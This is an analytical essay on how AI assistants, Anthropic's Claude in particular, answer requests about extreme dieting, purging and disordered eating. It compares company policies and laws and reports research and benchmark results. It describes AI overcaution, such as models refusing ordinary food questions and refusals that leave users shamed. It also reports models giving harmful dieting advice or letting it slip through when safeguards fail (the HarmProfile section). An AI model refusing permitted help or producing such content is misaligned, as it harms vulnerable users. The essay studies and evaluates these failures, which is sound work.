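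Anthropic's defenders can reply that figures help in treatment because a clinician chooses them for one patient and monitors the results. Claude can't weigh the patient or test their blood. Patients may also turn ordinary nutritional information into rules, as one of Winecoff and Klyman's experts warned. Most patients who need exact amounts can get them from their treatment team.

This reply justifies refusing to set a calorie target, but it is a weaker reason for refusing to explain a target that a dietitian has already set. It does not justify refusing the woman with diabetes if she needs an answer before dinner. The constitution could allow an exception for her, since Anthropic wants Claude to give basic safety information whenever a life is at risk, whatever an operator's instructions. It would still be better to write the exception into the rule than to hope that Claude infers it.

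**The rule works only if Claude detects the signs.** Anthropic doesn't define them in the prompt. Guilt about eating toast might count, and so might a request for 800 kilocalories a day. The models that Wang and colleagues tested often missed signs in questions from an eating-disorder forum. The rule also lasts only for the conversation. A user who can't get figures in one chat can open another, and unless Claude has some memory of the first, the rule won't apply until she shows signs again.

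The rule can also withhold figures from people who are well. In the earlier example, 125 people out of 1,000 expressed guilt after eating, and 95 of them were well. If guilt counts as a warning sign, the assistant gives none of the 125 any figures for the rest of the conversation, even for a half-marathon schedule. In the illustrative calculation, an ordinary weight-loss plan was narrowly the better choice for these users, so here the rule is stricter than weighing each user's wellbeing would be.

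A defender of the rule can answer that an assistant relying on judgement must also notice that something is wrong before it can respond well. The rule adds a fixed response once the assistant has noticed, so a user can't talk it out of that response ten messages later. This is a good reply, though it doesn't help the 95.

**The rule makes a special case of one illness.** When it appeared, some users asked whether Anthropic would add a paragraph for every kind of bad human behaviour. Another compared it to a warning label against leaning ladders on power lines, except that Claude can't ignore its prompt the way a person can ignore a label that doesn't apply.

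The prompts now contain many special cases, covering doses of children's medicines, illegal drugs and, in Fable 5.1, drawings of cartoon characters. Each addition gives a model more text to reconcile with the user's request. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Tariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, as saying that the company's newest class of models "want a smaller system prompt". He said Anthropic now tries to steer them through context instead of hard rules. He was talking about a programming tool, where a bad answer usually breaks code that a programmer can repair, but Anthropic has kept its hard rule on eating disorders and added another.

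Singling out this illness makes sense because a model instructed not to encourage disordered eating will recognise the problem with a starvation diet but may miss the problem with a sensible 2,000-calorie plan, which looks like exactly what the user needs. A general instruction to be caring could make that mistake more likely, because offering most people such a plan is caring. Tessa made a similar mistake when it recommended a moderate calorie deficit, and a working version of this rule would have prevented it.

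The comparison with warning labels also overlooks that the rule applies only when a user shows signs of disordered eating. A healthy man who asks for a high-protein meal plan and shows no such signs still gets his numbers. Claude would withhold them only if it misread him.

Some users expected Anthropic to build the rule into training and drop it from the next model's prompt. Anthropic has instead kept it in the prompts of at least three later models. Perhaps training hasn't made the behaviour reliable enough, or perhaps the company sees little harm in leaving two sentences in the prompt.

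### Other companies' policies

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model, while a specification or system prompt sets out how the model should act. A company can ban a use in its policy and still sell a model that helps with it, as the campaigners' tests of ChatGPT showed.

OpenAI's usage policies ban promoting or facilitating disordered eating, and promoting unhealthy dieting or exercise to minors. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, forbids encouraging or enabling self-harm for users of any age. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these, models should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and encourage them to seek support offline. Models should also take particular care with body image, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret, which would include a request for help hiding purging.

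In January 2026, OpenAI began using a model to predict users' ages from their accounts and behaviour so that it could apply its principles for teenagers. It said it would use the safer settings when unsure of a user's age. A 25-year-old woman with anorexia gets the adult rules, although she may be in as much danger as she was at 17.

Meta said in August 2025 that it was training its chatbots not to discuss disordered eating with teenagers and to direct them to expert help instead. This prevents some terrible answers, but a chatbot may also turn away a girl who has just told someone for the first time that she makes herself vomit, giving her only a list of phone numbers when she needs a better reply.

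| Company and document | What it forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies | Promoting or facilitating disordered eating | Whether a very restrictive plan for an adult counts |
| Google, guidelines for the Gemini app | Instructions for self-harm, including eating disorders | Whether a meal plan counts as instructions |
| Meta, policy for users of its Llama models | Promoting or facilitating self-harm, including eating disorders | How a model should answer someone who is ill |
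| Character.AI, terms of use | Glorifying eating disorders | Ordinary diet advice from a character |
| Anthropic, system prompts | Facilitating disordered eating, and giving numbers after signs of it | What counts as a sign |

Of these policies, only Anthropic's bans numbers that might be harmless to someone else. The other companies may have similar instructions that they don't publish. Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. But Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that the company also adds unpublished instructions for particular features. According to Claude, these include instructions about its memory, which could determine whether the ban on numbers carries over to the next chat.

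### What the law requires

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 classes content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for an eating disorder as among the most harmful to children, alongside pornography and content promoting suicide or self-harm. Since July 2025, social media services that allow such content have had to use effective age checks to keep children from seeing it. Adults may legally read it, but the Act requires the largest platforms to offer them tools for seeing less of it.

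Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for social media and search engines. Ofcom, the regulator, said in November 2024 that the Act also covers some chatbots, such as those that let users share characters they create or that search several websites. It therefore covers an "anorexia coach" chatbot that one user builds and others talk to. A private conversation with a chatbot that has neither feature can fall outside the Act. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That change alone would do little about pro-ana material, because most of it is harmful to children but not illegal.

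Australia's codes apply to chatbots more directly. The online safety regulator, eSafety, registered codes in September 2025 that name AI companion chatbots, and they took effect for those chatbots in March 2026. Services must prevent children from having chatbot conversations that are sexual or that encourage suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and higher-risk services must check users' ages. Companies that break the codes face fines of up to A$49.5 million.

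Both countries' rules on eating-disorder content mainly protect children. They leave companies to decide how an assistant should answer an adult who asks for an 800-kilocalorie plan.

### The rules applied to the four requests

Anthropic's documents are the most detailed, so they give the clearest picture of what a principle-based assistant would do.

The written rules don't settle how Claude should answer a request for an 800-kilocalorie diet that comes with no other context. The constitution favours an adult's autonomy, and the prompts for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 tell Claude to decline only when helping would create a concrete and specific risk of serious harm. But the same prompts tell it not to facilitate unhealthy approaches to eating, and to make sure in ambiguous cases that people are approaching things in a healthy way. The best reading is probably that Claude should explain why such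 diets need supervision and offer a more adequate plan. But if it treats the 800 kilocalories as a sign of disordered eating, the ban on numbers applies and it can't offer that plan either.

Claude may also be slow to ask what a diet plan is for, because Anthropic wants it to attempt an answer to an ambiguous request before asking for clarification. This approach suits a request for a birthday poem better than a request for a plan to eat very little, where asking about the purpose first would help.

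Once a user discloses an eating disorder, the rule requires Claude to decline the restrictive plan and give no calorie figures for a healthier one. Claude can still talk about what to cook tonight, or help the user write to her dietitian. Without the rule, Opus 4.6 would also have good grounds to refuse the 800-kilocalorie plan, but might well offer a 2,000-kilocalorie one instead. The rule is less clear about someone who recovered ten years ago and now wants advice on eating for a marathon. A past illness isn't obviously a present sign, so Claude would have to use its judgement.

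Every company's policy makes the purging request easy to refuse. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 also tells it to express concern directly, without asking safety assessment questions, if it suspects a mental health crisis. So Claude probably wouldn't ask whether the user has fainted, but it could tell them that fainting or an irregular heartbeat needs urgent care. It should direct an American user to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, since NEDA's old number no longer works.

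Under Anthropic's wording, Claude shouldn't create content that reinforces self-destructive behaviour "even if the person requests this". It would therefore refuse the pro-ana request for warm messages about fasting, however carefully the user had thought about wanting them. A rule that banned only dangerous instructions would miss this request, because the messages needn't contain any.

The rules are vaguer about how much company Claude should then provide. Sonnet 4.6's prompt told the model never to encourage users to keep talking to it, and to recognise when they need other sources of support. According to an automated summary that Willison published, Anthropic dropped similar instructions between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The constitution still discourages unhealthy dependence, but the more specific instructions were especially useful for cases where someone is hungry at midnight and wants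 a companion to help them avoid eating.

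## What an answer can say besides yes or no

Written rules can require an assistant to decline an 800-kilocalorie plan but leave almost everything else in the reply open. One assistant might say only "I can't help with that", which is no use to the person asking. Another might give a more useful refusal by explaining why, asking what the diet is for and offering to plan a dinner instead.

### Six choices in one answer

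An assistant makes at least six choices when it answers a request about extreme dieting.

| Choice | How it can help | How it can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Supply what the user asked for | A well person gets what they came for | An ill person gets a way to starve |
| Give numbers | A patient can follow a dietitian's plan | Figures become rules or targets to beat |
| Name a concern | The user learns that something may be wrong | A wrong guess offends, and a right one can shame |
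| Ask a question | The answer may show who is asking | It can feel like an interrogation |
| Offer safer help | The user has a reason to stay and talk | "Healthy" advice may still be about eating less |
| Refer the user elsewhere | They may reach treatment | They may feel that the assistant is getting rid of them |

Whether an answer supplies the requested content matters most, because kindness elsewhere in the answer can't undo the harm. Wang and colleagues told their grader to judge an answer by its likely effect on a vulnerable reader, regardless of its tone, and not to excuse harmful advice because it came with a disclaimer. By that standard, a partial refusal, which warns the user and then provides the plan, is a harmful answer.

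*All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on AI in eating-disorder care, warns that feedback based only on calorie counts looks objective but can reinforce disordered behaviour. This supports Anthropic's rule against giving figures after a user shows signs of disordered eating. NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England, also recommends that people with anorexia get dietary counselling only as part of multidisciplinary care, which an assistant can't provide on its own.

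Even a moderate diet can be the wrong thing to offer. NICE advises people in individual therapy for binge eating disorder to eat regular meals and snacks and not to try to lose weight during treatment, because dieting is likely to trigger binges. Someone who binges may understandably ask a chatbot for a sensible diet, but an assistant that knows about the bingeing should hesitate before writing one.

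Raising a concern is harder to get right. NICE tells clinicians not to diagnose an eating disorder from a screening questionnaire alone, so an assistant with only three messages has too little evidence to tell a user they have one. NICE also reminds clinicians that people with eating disorders may find the subject distressing and are vulnerable to shame, which is a good reason to raise any concern gently.

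### Ten invented teenagers

Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues (2025), in *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, looked at how chatbots made these choices with young users. They invented ten adolescents aged 10 to 15 and wrote each one a script in simple language, with advice from people who had experience of eating disorders. There were two adolescents for each of five situations:

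- curious about their weight
- curious about dieting, because their friends were doing it
- upset by a comment about their weight
- unhappy with how they looked next to other people
- possibly ill with an eating disorder

Health professionals had told the last two that they were underweight. They still wanted to lose weight quickly and in secret, and they didn't trust their parents or doctors.

The researchers ran each script once through ChatGPT 3.5 and once through Anthropic's Claude Instant, then sorted the content of the 20 conversations into themes. Both chatbots were friendly, discouraged crash diets and tended to turn questions about weight into questions about health. They gave their advice as lists and didn't ask for more information.

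The chatbots repeatedly brought up weight when giving health advice. They often encouraged balanced meals and gave tips on eating less in the same conversation. When adolescents asked about diets, the chatbots sometimes listed commercial ones, even when the user had given their age. They handled questions about appearance better, discussing how bodies differ and the user's other strengths, and mostly leaving out weight management.

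In every conversation the chatbots suggested talking to a trusted adult or a professional, but they never pointed to a regulated source of help such as the National Health Service. When the two possibly ill adolescents rejected the idea of talking to their parents or doctors, the chatbots explained how to have a constructive conversation with them. This was decent advice, but Sheen and colleagues thought the models probably couldn't recognise that wanting to lose weight secretly was a warning sign. They suggest that when a user expresses this wish, a chatbot should stop giving advice on food and exercise and direct the user to support.

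The researchers collected these conversations between December 2023 and January 2024, so they are weak evidence of what an assistant would write today. They also ran each script only once, which is a small sample of what even those models might have written. The mistake they found still matters because it is easy to miss. A reply can decline to give a crash diet, sound kind and recommend talking to an adult while also teaching a worried ten-year-old to eat less.

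### Longer, politer and still harmful

In *Generative AI for eating disorders*, Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human replies to forum posts. They took 3,634 posts from eating-disorder communities on Reddit, along with 22,359 replies that other users had written before the pandemic. They then prompted GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral models to offer peer support in reply to every post, and used software to compare the word choice and style of the two sets of replies.

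The AI replies were generally longer and more polite than the human ones, but more repetitive and less creative. Their apparent empathy varied by model. Clinicians who checked 100 of the AI replies for possible harm found some that could reinforce eating-disorder behaviours, some that assumed losing weight was good, and some that gave general health advice but ignored the writer's feelings or situation. Every model produced some harmful content.

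There were four AI replies to each post, about 14,500 in all, and the clinicians read fewer than 1% of them. They looked for harm only in the AI replies, and strangers on Reddit give plenty of bad advice too, so the study doesn't show that the forums were safer. But the posts averaged about six human replies each, and a sensible reply can correct a bad one. A chatbot user gets a single reply, so nobody else is there to disagree if it is based on the assumption that she ought to lose weight.

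Assistants are more reliable when they give general information. Linardon cites a comparison in which three models gave mostly accurate and consistent answers to parents' questions about anorexia. An explanation of what anorexia does to the body can be the same for everyone who asks, while advice about whether to eat less has to depend on the person.

### Refusing without leaving the person alone

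A flat refusal avoids that bad advice, but it may hurt someone who has finally told a chatbot what is wrong. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 Americans who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Thirteen of the users had experienced refusals. In the interviews, users described feeling shame, anger and the loss of a friend. One professional thought that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

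One woman came to prefer blunt refusals to softer ones that politely steered the conversation elsewhere, because with the blunt ones she could at least tell what was happening.

The survey showed milder reactions than the interviews. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users gave example refusals an average rating of 3.64 and professionals gave them 4.07, both close to neutral. With so few participants, the difference could easily be chance. Participants expected refusals to do more good in the long term (4.07) than immediately (3.49). One man had been furious at ChatGPT's advice to get help but later decided the advice was right. The examples came from news stories and Reddit, where people mostly post about bad experiences, and the study wasn't about eating disorders in particular.

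Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call this kind of damage "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They recommend that the assistant acknowledge what the user feels, explain its limits in plain language, offer two to four safe options and help with the next step. Their paper is a viewpoint with no new data. The full procedure has ten stages, which a man who asked for a meal plan would find exhausting, especially when the assistant asks how he feels about its limits. But an assistant can cover the useful parts in three or four sentences.

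The users Tang and colleagues studied also wanted the assistant to ask what they meant before refusing. They preferred refusals that blamed the system instead of them, such as an app's message that it was still learning to talk about a subject. That message would be untrue for a diet plan, but giving a reason that applies to everyone also avoids blaming the user.

Referrals annoyed many of them. One man who got a stock line about seeing a doctor said he had a telephone and knew doctors existed. A woman worried that calling the American crisis line could bring police to her door. The professionals still generally wanted chatbots to refer people, because they thought AI too unpredictable in a crisis. NICE is firmer and tells clinicians who suspect an eating disorder after an initial assessment to refer the person immediately to a specialist service.

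The assistant should still refer people to support, but more helpfully. It can say who to contact in the user's own country and why, check that the service still exists, and offer to help write the first sentence of the message. The evidence that refusals do lasting harm is thin. It is a fair reason to keep talking after saying no, but not to supply a starvation diet.

### When a warning might make things worse

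An assistant can warn that starvation damages the heart, but eating-disorder educators have worried for decades that such warnings can backfire, by teaching people behaviours they hadn't thought of or by making the illness seem glamorous or normal.

*Development of guidelines for giving community presentations about eating disorders* (Doley, Hart and colleagues, 2017) reviews the evidence on the effects of such talks, which is mixed. In the best-known study, of 788 college women, some heard two young women talk about their own eating disorders, including the worst symptoms. Four weeks later, the listeners reported more symptoms than the women who hadn't heard the talk, though the difference had disappeared by twelve weeks. The listeners also thought eating disorders were more common on campus, and the researchers suspected that the talk had made the disorders seem normal. If so, an assistant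 should be careful about reassuring someone that lots of people do this.

Two meta-analyses of prevention programmes found no sign that they caused harm. A pilot study of 46 schoolgirls seemed to show more dieting six months after a course, but it had no control group, and a later controlled study didn't find the same thing. But some people with eating disorders say they have used memoirs of the illness as guidebooks. This suggests that describing the details of what someone did is much riskier than saying it was dangerous.

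Doley and colleagues then asked 26 people, some professionals and some recovered from an eating disorder, to rate advice for public talks. Everyone agreed that speakers should give information about support services and make asking for help seem normal. The panel was small, and half had dropped out by the last round, but its members disagreed on one point that bears directly on diet requests. About nine in ten professionals wanted speakers to say that dieting often leads to weight gain, compared with only about half of the recovered panellists. One recovered panellist objected to treating weight gain as "the monster under the bed".

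That objection applies to a natural answer to the bare diet request, that crash diets don't work because the weight comes back. This may well be the argument most likely to persuade a healthy dieter, but it reinforces the fear of gaining weight in someone with anorexia.

Clinicians do give some warnings. NICE's recommended therapy for anorexia includes explaining the risks of malnutrition, though a therapist gives the explanation and can see how the patient reacts. An assistant can reasonably name a danger in general terms and say what to do about it. It should leave out weights, amounts, methods and vivid stories, because they add little to the warning and an ill reader could use them.

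### Safety advice for someone who is already purging

The purging request raises the harder question of whether the assistant should tell the user how to make purging less harmful. The assistant won't explain how to purge or how to hide it, but the user may well purge tonight anyway.

NICE does this with patients. It asks clinicians to encourage people who are vomiting to have regular dental and medical reviews, and to advise them on protecting their teeth. For people who misuse laxatives, it recommends telling them that laxatives don't reduce the calories they absorb, and advising them to cut down gradually and stop. Nobody has to stop purging first to get this advice. (The point about calories has the same weakness as the warning about weight gain, since it appeals to the wish to be thin. It is also true, and it takes away the main reason for doing it.)

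Harm reduction, which began in drug treatment in the 1980s, means making a dangerous behaviour safer when someone isn't going to stop. Janse Van Rensburg (2020) argues for it as a person living with an eating disorder in *COVID19, the pandemic which may exemplify a need for harm-reduction approaches*. On this view, treatment should reduce the risk of death and help someone find a life worth living with the disorder, even if the behaviours continue.

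Birch, Downs and Ayton (2024), in *Harm reduction in severe and long-standing Anorexia Nervosa*, are much more wary of harm reduction. In anorexia, it usually means that clinician and patient agree on a weight below the healthy range. Birch and colleagues found no randomised trials of this approach. In one outreach programme using it, patients' symptoms fell and their weight rose slightly, but their quality of life didn't clearly improve. Only 15 of those patients had anorexia. Starvation also keeps damaging the body at the agreed weight, whereas a safer drug supply removes some of the danger of drug use. Some people who have had anorexia for years say that patients can take the approach as permission to stay ill. Birch and colleagues accept harm reduction only as a step towards recovery.

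James Downs, who had severe anorexia, writes that he could explain the risk to his heart eloquently while his potassium was low enough to kill him, and that the low potassium itself left him unable to think properly. Telling a user about electrolytes is therefore not enough. The user also needs a blood test, which a chatbot can't do, and somebody who knows what has been happening.

The worry about permission is strongest when a clinician agrees to a lower goal for treatment. It is much weaker for a warning that fainting or an irregular heartbeat needs urgent care, because the warning doesn't make purging easier to do or harder to notice. Some other safety advice, such as tips on protecting teeth, could also help someone hide the illness for longer, because damaged teeth are among the signs that NICE wants professionals to look out for. An assistant would do better to encourage the user to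 see a dentist, who can treat the damage and may also ask about it.

### Two model answers

Reading down the first column of each table gives a complete answer. The reasons for declining are the parts best supported by evidence. Most of the other parts are based on clinical opinion or on what users say they prefer.

For the bare diet request:

| Sentence | Choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "I won't write an 800-calorie plan, because anyone eating that little needs a doctor keeping an eye on them." | Withholds the plan, for a reason that isn't about this user | Evidence that the diet can be used safely comes from supervised treatment, as in the DiRECT trial; declining is a judgement |
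| "That matters most if you take medicine for diabetes or blood pressure, because a doctor may need to change your dose." | Gives safety information | Evidence, from the handling of these drugs in DiRECT |
| "What are you hoping will change?" | Asks a question | Opinion, supported by the users whom Tang and colleagues interviewed |
| "If you want to lose weight gradually, I can help you plan some filling meals for the week." | Offers safer help, without numbers | Opinion, and eating-disorder experts disagree about it |
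| "And if food or your weight is on your mind more than you'd like, you can tell me, or talk to your doctor about it." | Raises a concern without diagnosing, and refers | Opinion: Doley and colleagues' whole panel wanted to make seeking help seem normal |

The fourth sentence is the most debatable. A more cautious assistant would wait for the user to answer the question before offering any help with losing weight. Offering it at once saves a healthy person another round of messages, but it also means sometimes offering it to someone who is ill.

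For the diet request after disclosure:

| Sentence | Choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not going to write this plan, because you're recovering from anorexia and eating so little could set you back." | Withholds the plan and says honestly why | Evidence on malnutrition, and NICE's view that weight gain is key to other improvements |
| "You haven't done anything wrong by asking." | Takes away blame | Opinion, based on users' accounts of feeling shamed by refusals |
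| "Has something made eating harder today?" | Asks without guessing at a cause | Opinion |
| "If you have a meal plan from your treatment team, I can keep you company through the next meal on it, and we don't need to count anything." | Offers safer help, without numbers | Opinion, in line with NICE's advice to leave dietary counselling to a team |
| "I can also help you write to someone on the team, even if it only says that you wanted to cut back today." | Refers her to people who know her | Opinion: users disliked generic referrals, and this one is specific |

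This answer contains no warning about her heart, because she has probably heard one many times and nothing she has written suggests immediate danger. If she had mentioned fainting, advice to get urgent care would come first.

It also assumes that she has a treatment team. If she says she doesn't, the last two sentences have to change. NICE wants people with anorexia who have left treatment, and whose problems aren't severe, to know that they can ask their GP to refer them again at any time. In England, the assistant could help her write that request.

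## How current assistants perform in tests

An assistant that can write answers like these may not do so when a user asks. Companies and researchers test this by sending it prepared messages and grading the replies. The grade depends heavily on which messages they send and what they count as a pass.

### Four things to measure

Testers have to count both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. An assistant that refused every request mentioning food would never give a harmful answer, but it would be useless to anyone who wanted a soup recipe. Counting only refusals wouldn't work either, because an assistant that answered everything would also write pro-anorexia messages. Testers also need to know whether the assistant notices subtle signs of illness and whether it still behaves well twenty messages into a conversation.

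| What to measure | How to test it | A bad assistant that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Send dangerous requests and count the replies that help | One that refuses everything about food |
| Over-refusal | Send harmless requests and count the refusals | One that answers everything |
| Recognition of subtle cues | Put a sign of illness in an ordinary message and see whether the reply takes it into account | One that treats every user as ill |
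| Behaviour over many turns | Keep the conversation going and grade all of it | One that ends the chat at the first sign of trouble |

Current models can err towards refusing too much or too little. In tests by Pucci and colleagues, Gemma wrote no restrictive plans for people who disclosed an eating disorder, but it also refused nearly all of those who asked about an ordinary food such as butter. The models that Wang and colleagues tested refused almost nobody and often missed signs of illness.

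An overall score also depends on the mix of questions. The clinician who worked with Pucci and colleagues read roughly equal numbers of answers from each of the four combinations of context and request. This is a sensible way to examine every combination, but real users' requests aren't evenly split among the four, so the share of safe answers in such a sample isn't the share users would get.

### Anthropic's own scores

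When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card, a document describing how it tested the model. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on eating disorders. For Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic tested disordered eating separately from suicide and self-harm. Separate testing is useful because a model that responds well to conversations about suicide can get a good combined score even if it responds badly to requests about dieting.

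The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has results for five models. Anthropic sent each model single messages, some risky and some benign. The risky ones included requests for calorie targets below safe thresholds and for ways to conceal restriction. The benign ones were general questions about nutrition, body image, and treatment and recovery. Anthropic tested the models through the API with no system prompt, then again with Claude.ai's default system prompt. Anthropic doesn't offer Mythos 5 on Claude.ai, so that model has results only for the test without a system prompt.

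| Model | Harmless answers to risky requests, no system prompt | The same, on Claude.ai | Benign requests refused, no system prompt | The same, on Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 95.69% | 99.43% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 96.89% | 99.67% | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| Sonnet 5 | 97.07% | 99.55% | 0.09% | 0.31% |
| Fable 5 | 97.88% | 99.64% | 0% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.88% | – | 0% | – |

The models achieved these high scores while refusing almost no benign requests. Adding the system prompt reduced Fable 5.1's failures from about 43 to about 6 per 1,000 risky requests. Across the four models with results both with and without the prompt, it reduced failures by between 83% and 89%. Anthropic's rule against giving figures after signs of disordered eating probably explains some of this reduction, but the card has no results for that rule alone.

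The lower scores matter for products that other companies build on Claude without adding their own safeguards, because users of those products face a rate closer to the 43 in 1,000.

These rates can replace the invented ones in the earlier calculation about persistent users. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer from Fable 5.1 is

1 − 0.9943¹⁰ ≈ 6%

on Claude.ai and

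1 − 0.9569¹⁰ ≈ 36%

without the system prompt, though real attempts aren't independent.

Without a system prompt, the new model had a failure rate of 4.3%, about double the 2.1% for Mythos 5, and the gap is wider than the two margins of error combined. Anthropic describes the two models' results as comparable, which is generous for this version. On Claude.ai, the difference between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 was small enough to be chance, so most people who chat with Claude directly wouldn't have noticed a change.

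Scores from different cards aren't comparable, because Anthropic updates the tests and then reruns the older models. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. If another company reported 98% on its own prompts, readers couldn't tell whether its model was worse than Claude or its prompts were harder.

Anthropic has since released newer models. It described Opus 5.5's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5 in the newer model's card, also from September. In November, it replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

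### How hard the questions were

Gupta and Tanwisuth used two measures, d′ for how well a model tells safe requests from unsafe ones and c for how readily it refuses. Applying these measures to Anthropic's test gives a rough idea of how difficult it was. The calculation has to count every harmless answer to a risky request as a refusal, which is not quite accurate because a model can also answer such a request safely.

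| Sonnet 5 | No system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Risky requests answered harmlessly | 97.07% | 99.55% |
| Benign requests refused | 0.09% | 0.31% |
| d′ | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The system prompt mostly made Sonnet 5 more cautious and only slightly improved its discrimination. Gupta and Tanwisuth found the same pattern with other kinds of requests.

A d′ of 5 is very high. Guilt after eating, the clue used as an illustration, had a d′ of only about 1.5. The figure is most likely so high because the two sets of messages are easy to tell apart. A request for help hiding restriction doesn't look much like a general question about body image.

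Many of the hardest requests fall between the two sets. For example, someone who has mentioned feeling disgusting after eating toast may ask for a moderate weight-loss plan. The plan contains no unsafely low calorie target, and the request would look benign without the remark about toast. Tessa went wrong on roughly this kind of request. Judging by Anthropic's examples, neither set concentrates on such cases.

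An average score can also hide poor results on one kind of message. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the risky messages were subtle and that all of Fable 5.1's failures without a system prompt were on those messages. It would have failed on 43% of the subtle messages and still scored 95.69% overall.

The near-zero refusal rates have a similar limit, because general questions about nutrition are the easiest to answer. A fairer test of over-refusal would include questions from a patient on a supervised very-low-calorie diet who feels dizzy, or a woman with bulimia and type 1 diabetes who needs to know how much carbohydrate is in her dinner. Claude might reply to her warmly and at length but leave out the figure, and a tester who counted only refusals would probably record that as a success.

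### When the conversation goes on

In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic's policy experts describe what they noticed when reading longer test conversations about disordered eating, but the card gives no score for these conversations. For suicide and self-harm, it gives scores for both single messages and longer conversations, and the two sets of scores differ greatly.

| Model | Single risky messages answered harmlessly, no system prompt | Longer conversations handled appropriately, no system prompt | The same, on Claude.ai |
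|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 60% | 94% |
| Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% | 90% |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% | 90% |
| Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | 99.67% | 54% | – |

Mythos 5 scored best on single messages and worst on longer conversations, but the ranking on longer conversations means little. Fable 5.1's score of 60% has a margin of error of 14 percentage points. If that is a conventional 95% margin, Anthropic graded only about 50 conversations.

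The fall from 99% to 60% also has more than one cause. Handling a whole conversation appropriately is a stricter standard than giving one harmless reply, and testers may have chosen difficult conversations. Claude's scores on disordered eating would not necessarily fall as much. But Winecoff and Klyman's experts described harms that build up slowly over many exchanges, so single-message tests seem likely to miss even more about eating disorders than about suicide.

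Anthropic's reviewers found that when users described restrictive eating, the new model still tended to calculate figures such as calorie estimates. It did this mostly to persuade them to eat more, but someone with anorexia may treat the estimate as an upper limit. The model was also more willing than Mythos 5 to comment on users' health from photographs of their bodies. The system prompt reduced both problems.

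The model had improved in other respects. It was less likely to volunteer a personal calorie estimate to someone who described bingeing or purging. It was also less likely to promise that it would always be available, or to present itself as a confidant. A search for dangerous content would miss such promises because they contain no dieting advice, but they could matter a lot to a lonely user trying to fast through the night.

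Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these faults. But its own staff chose and judged the conversations, and without a score, outsiders can't check how often the faults occurred or whether the next model has fewer.

### Clinicians' benchmarks

In May 2026, mpathic, a Seattle company founded by clinicians, launched mPACT, a set of tests of how leading models handle high-risk conversations (mpathic, 2026). Its first three benchmarks cover suicide risk, eating disorders and misinformation.

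Licensed clinicians write the scenarios for mpathic's tests and include both open and subtle expressions of risk, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Trained psychologists then hold longer conversations with each chatbot. mpathic grades the replies for both helpful and harmful behaviour, and assesses how well the model detects a problem, interprets what it has noticed and responds. Over-refusal is also worth measuring, but the tests miss it because every scenario that Axios describes contains some risk.

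GeekWire, a technology news site, reported that across the three benchmarks, leading models generally avoided harmful responses and often recognised distress, but consistently fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate in a real crisis. That finding combines eating disorders with two quite different subjects, so it doesn't show how far short the models fell on eating disorders alone.

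mpathic is a for-profit company, and the leading AI laboratories pay it for advice on improving their models in exactly these conversations. Its interests pull in two directions. It sells more advice if models need it, but it has little reason to embarrass its customers. Neither makes the findings wrong, and a company that employs clinicians to read these conversations will notice things that a keyword search can't. Still, the result would carry more weight if a group with nothing to sell repeated it.

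Clinicians to rate replies may be hard to find, because their time is expensive. *K-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for high-risk mental health conversations, received money from a British research council's network and from a company, Kivira Health, which paid for the engineering. Six named clinicians rated its transcripts after training and calibration on the scoring guide. Without such training, one clinician may mark a reply down for offering any food advice while another passes it, so the score depends on who read it.

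Real care also doesn't always meet clinicians' standard for an adequate response. In Linardon and Messer's comparison, fewer than half of the clinicians identified a possible eating disorder from a written description, even when the patient's weight was low. A model can fall short of good care and still do no worse than a hurried appointment. Testers could compare models with people by having people reply to the same conversations and giving both sets of replies to graders who don't know which came from a model.

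### What models can produce when safeguards fail

In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what models write when their safety training fails. They gave 23 leading models work tasks that led them to produce harmful text without being explicitly asked for it. The researchers collected 80,539 pieces of this text in 15 categories and 57 subcategories. Eating disorders are one subcategory of self-harm, alongside suicide and self-injury, and the three together account for 5,031 pieces.

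They scored how harmful each model's text was by averaging two results:

H = 0.5 × StrongREJECT + 0.5 × win rate.

StrongREJECT is an automated grader that rates harmfulness from 0 to 1. The win rate is how often another model judged the text more harmful than a competitor's. The two measures correlated only moderately (0.41). The win rate makes up half of H, so a model's H would change if the researchers compared it with different competitors, even if its text stayed the same.

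Every model produced harmful text in all 15 categories, and overall scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.70. Ma and colleagues conclude that harmfulness increases with a model's general ability, but that correlation was weak and could be due to chance (r = 0.35, p = 0.149). Their evidence is stronger that more capable models cover a wider range of harmful subjects (r = 0.55, p = 0.018).

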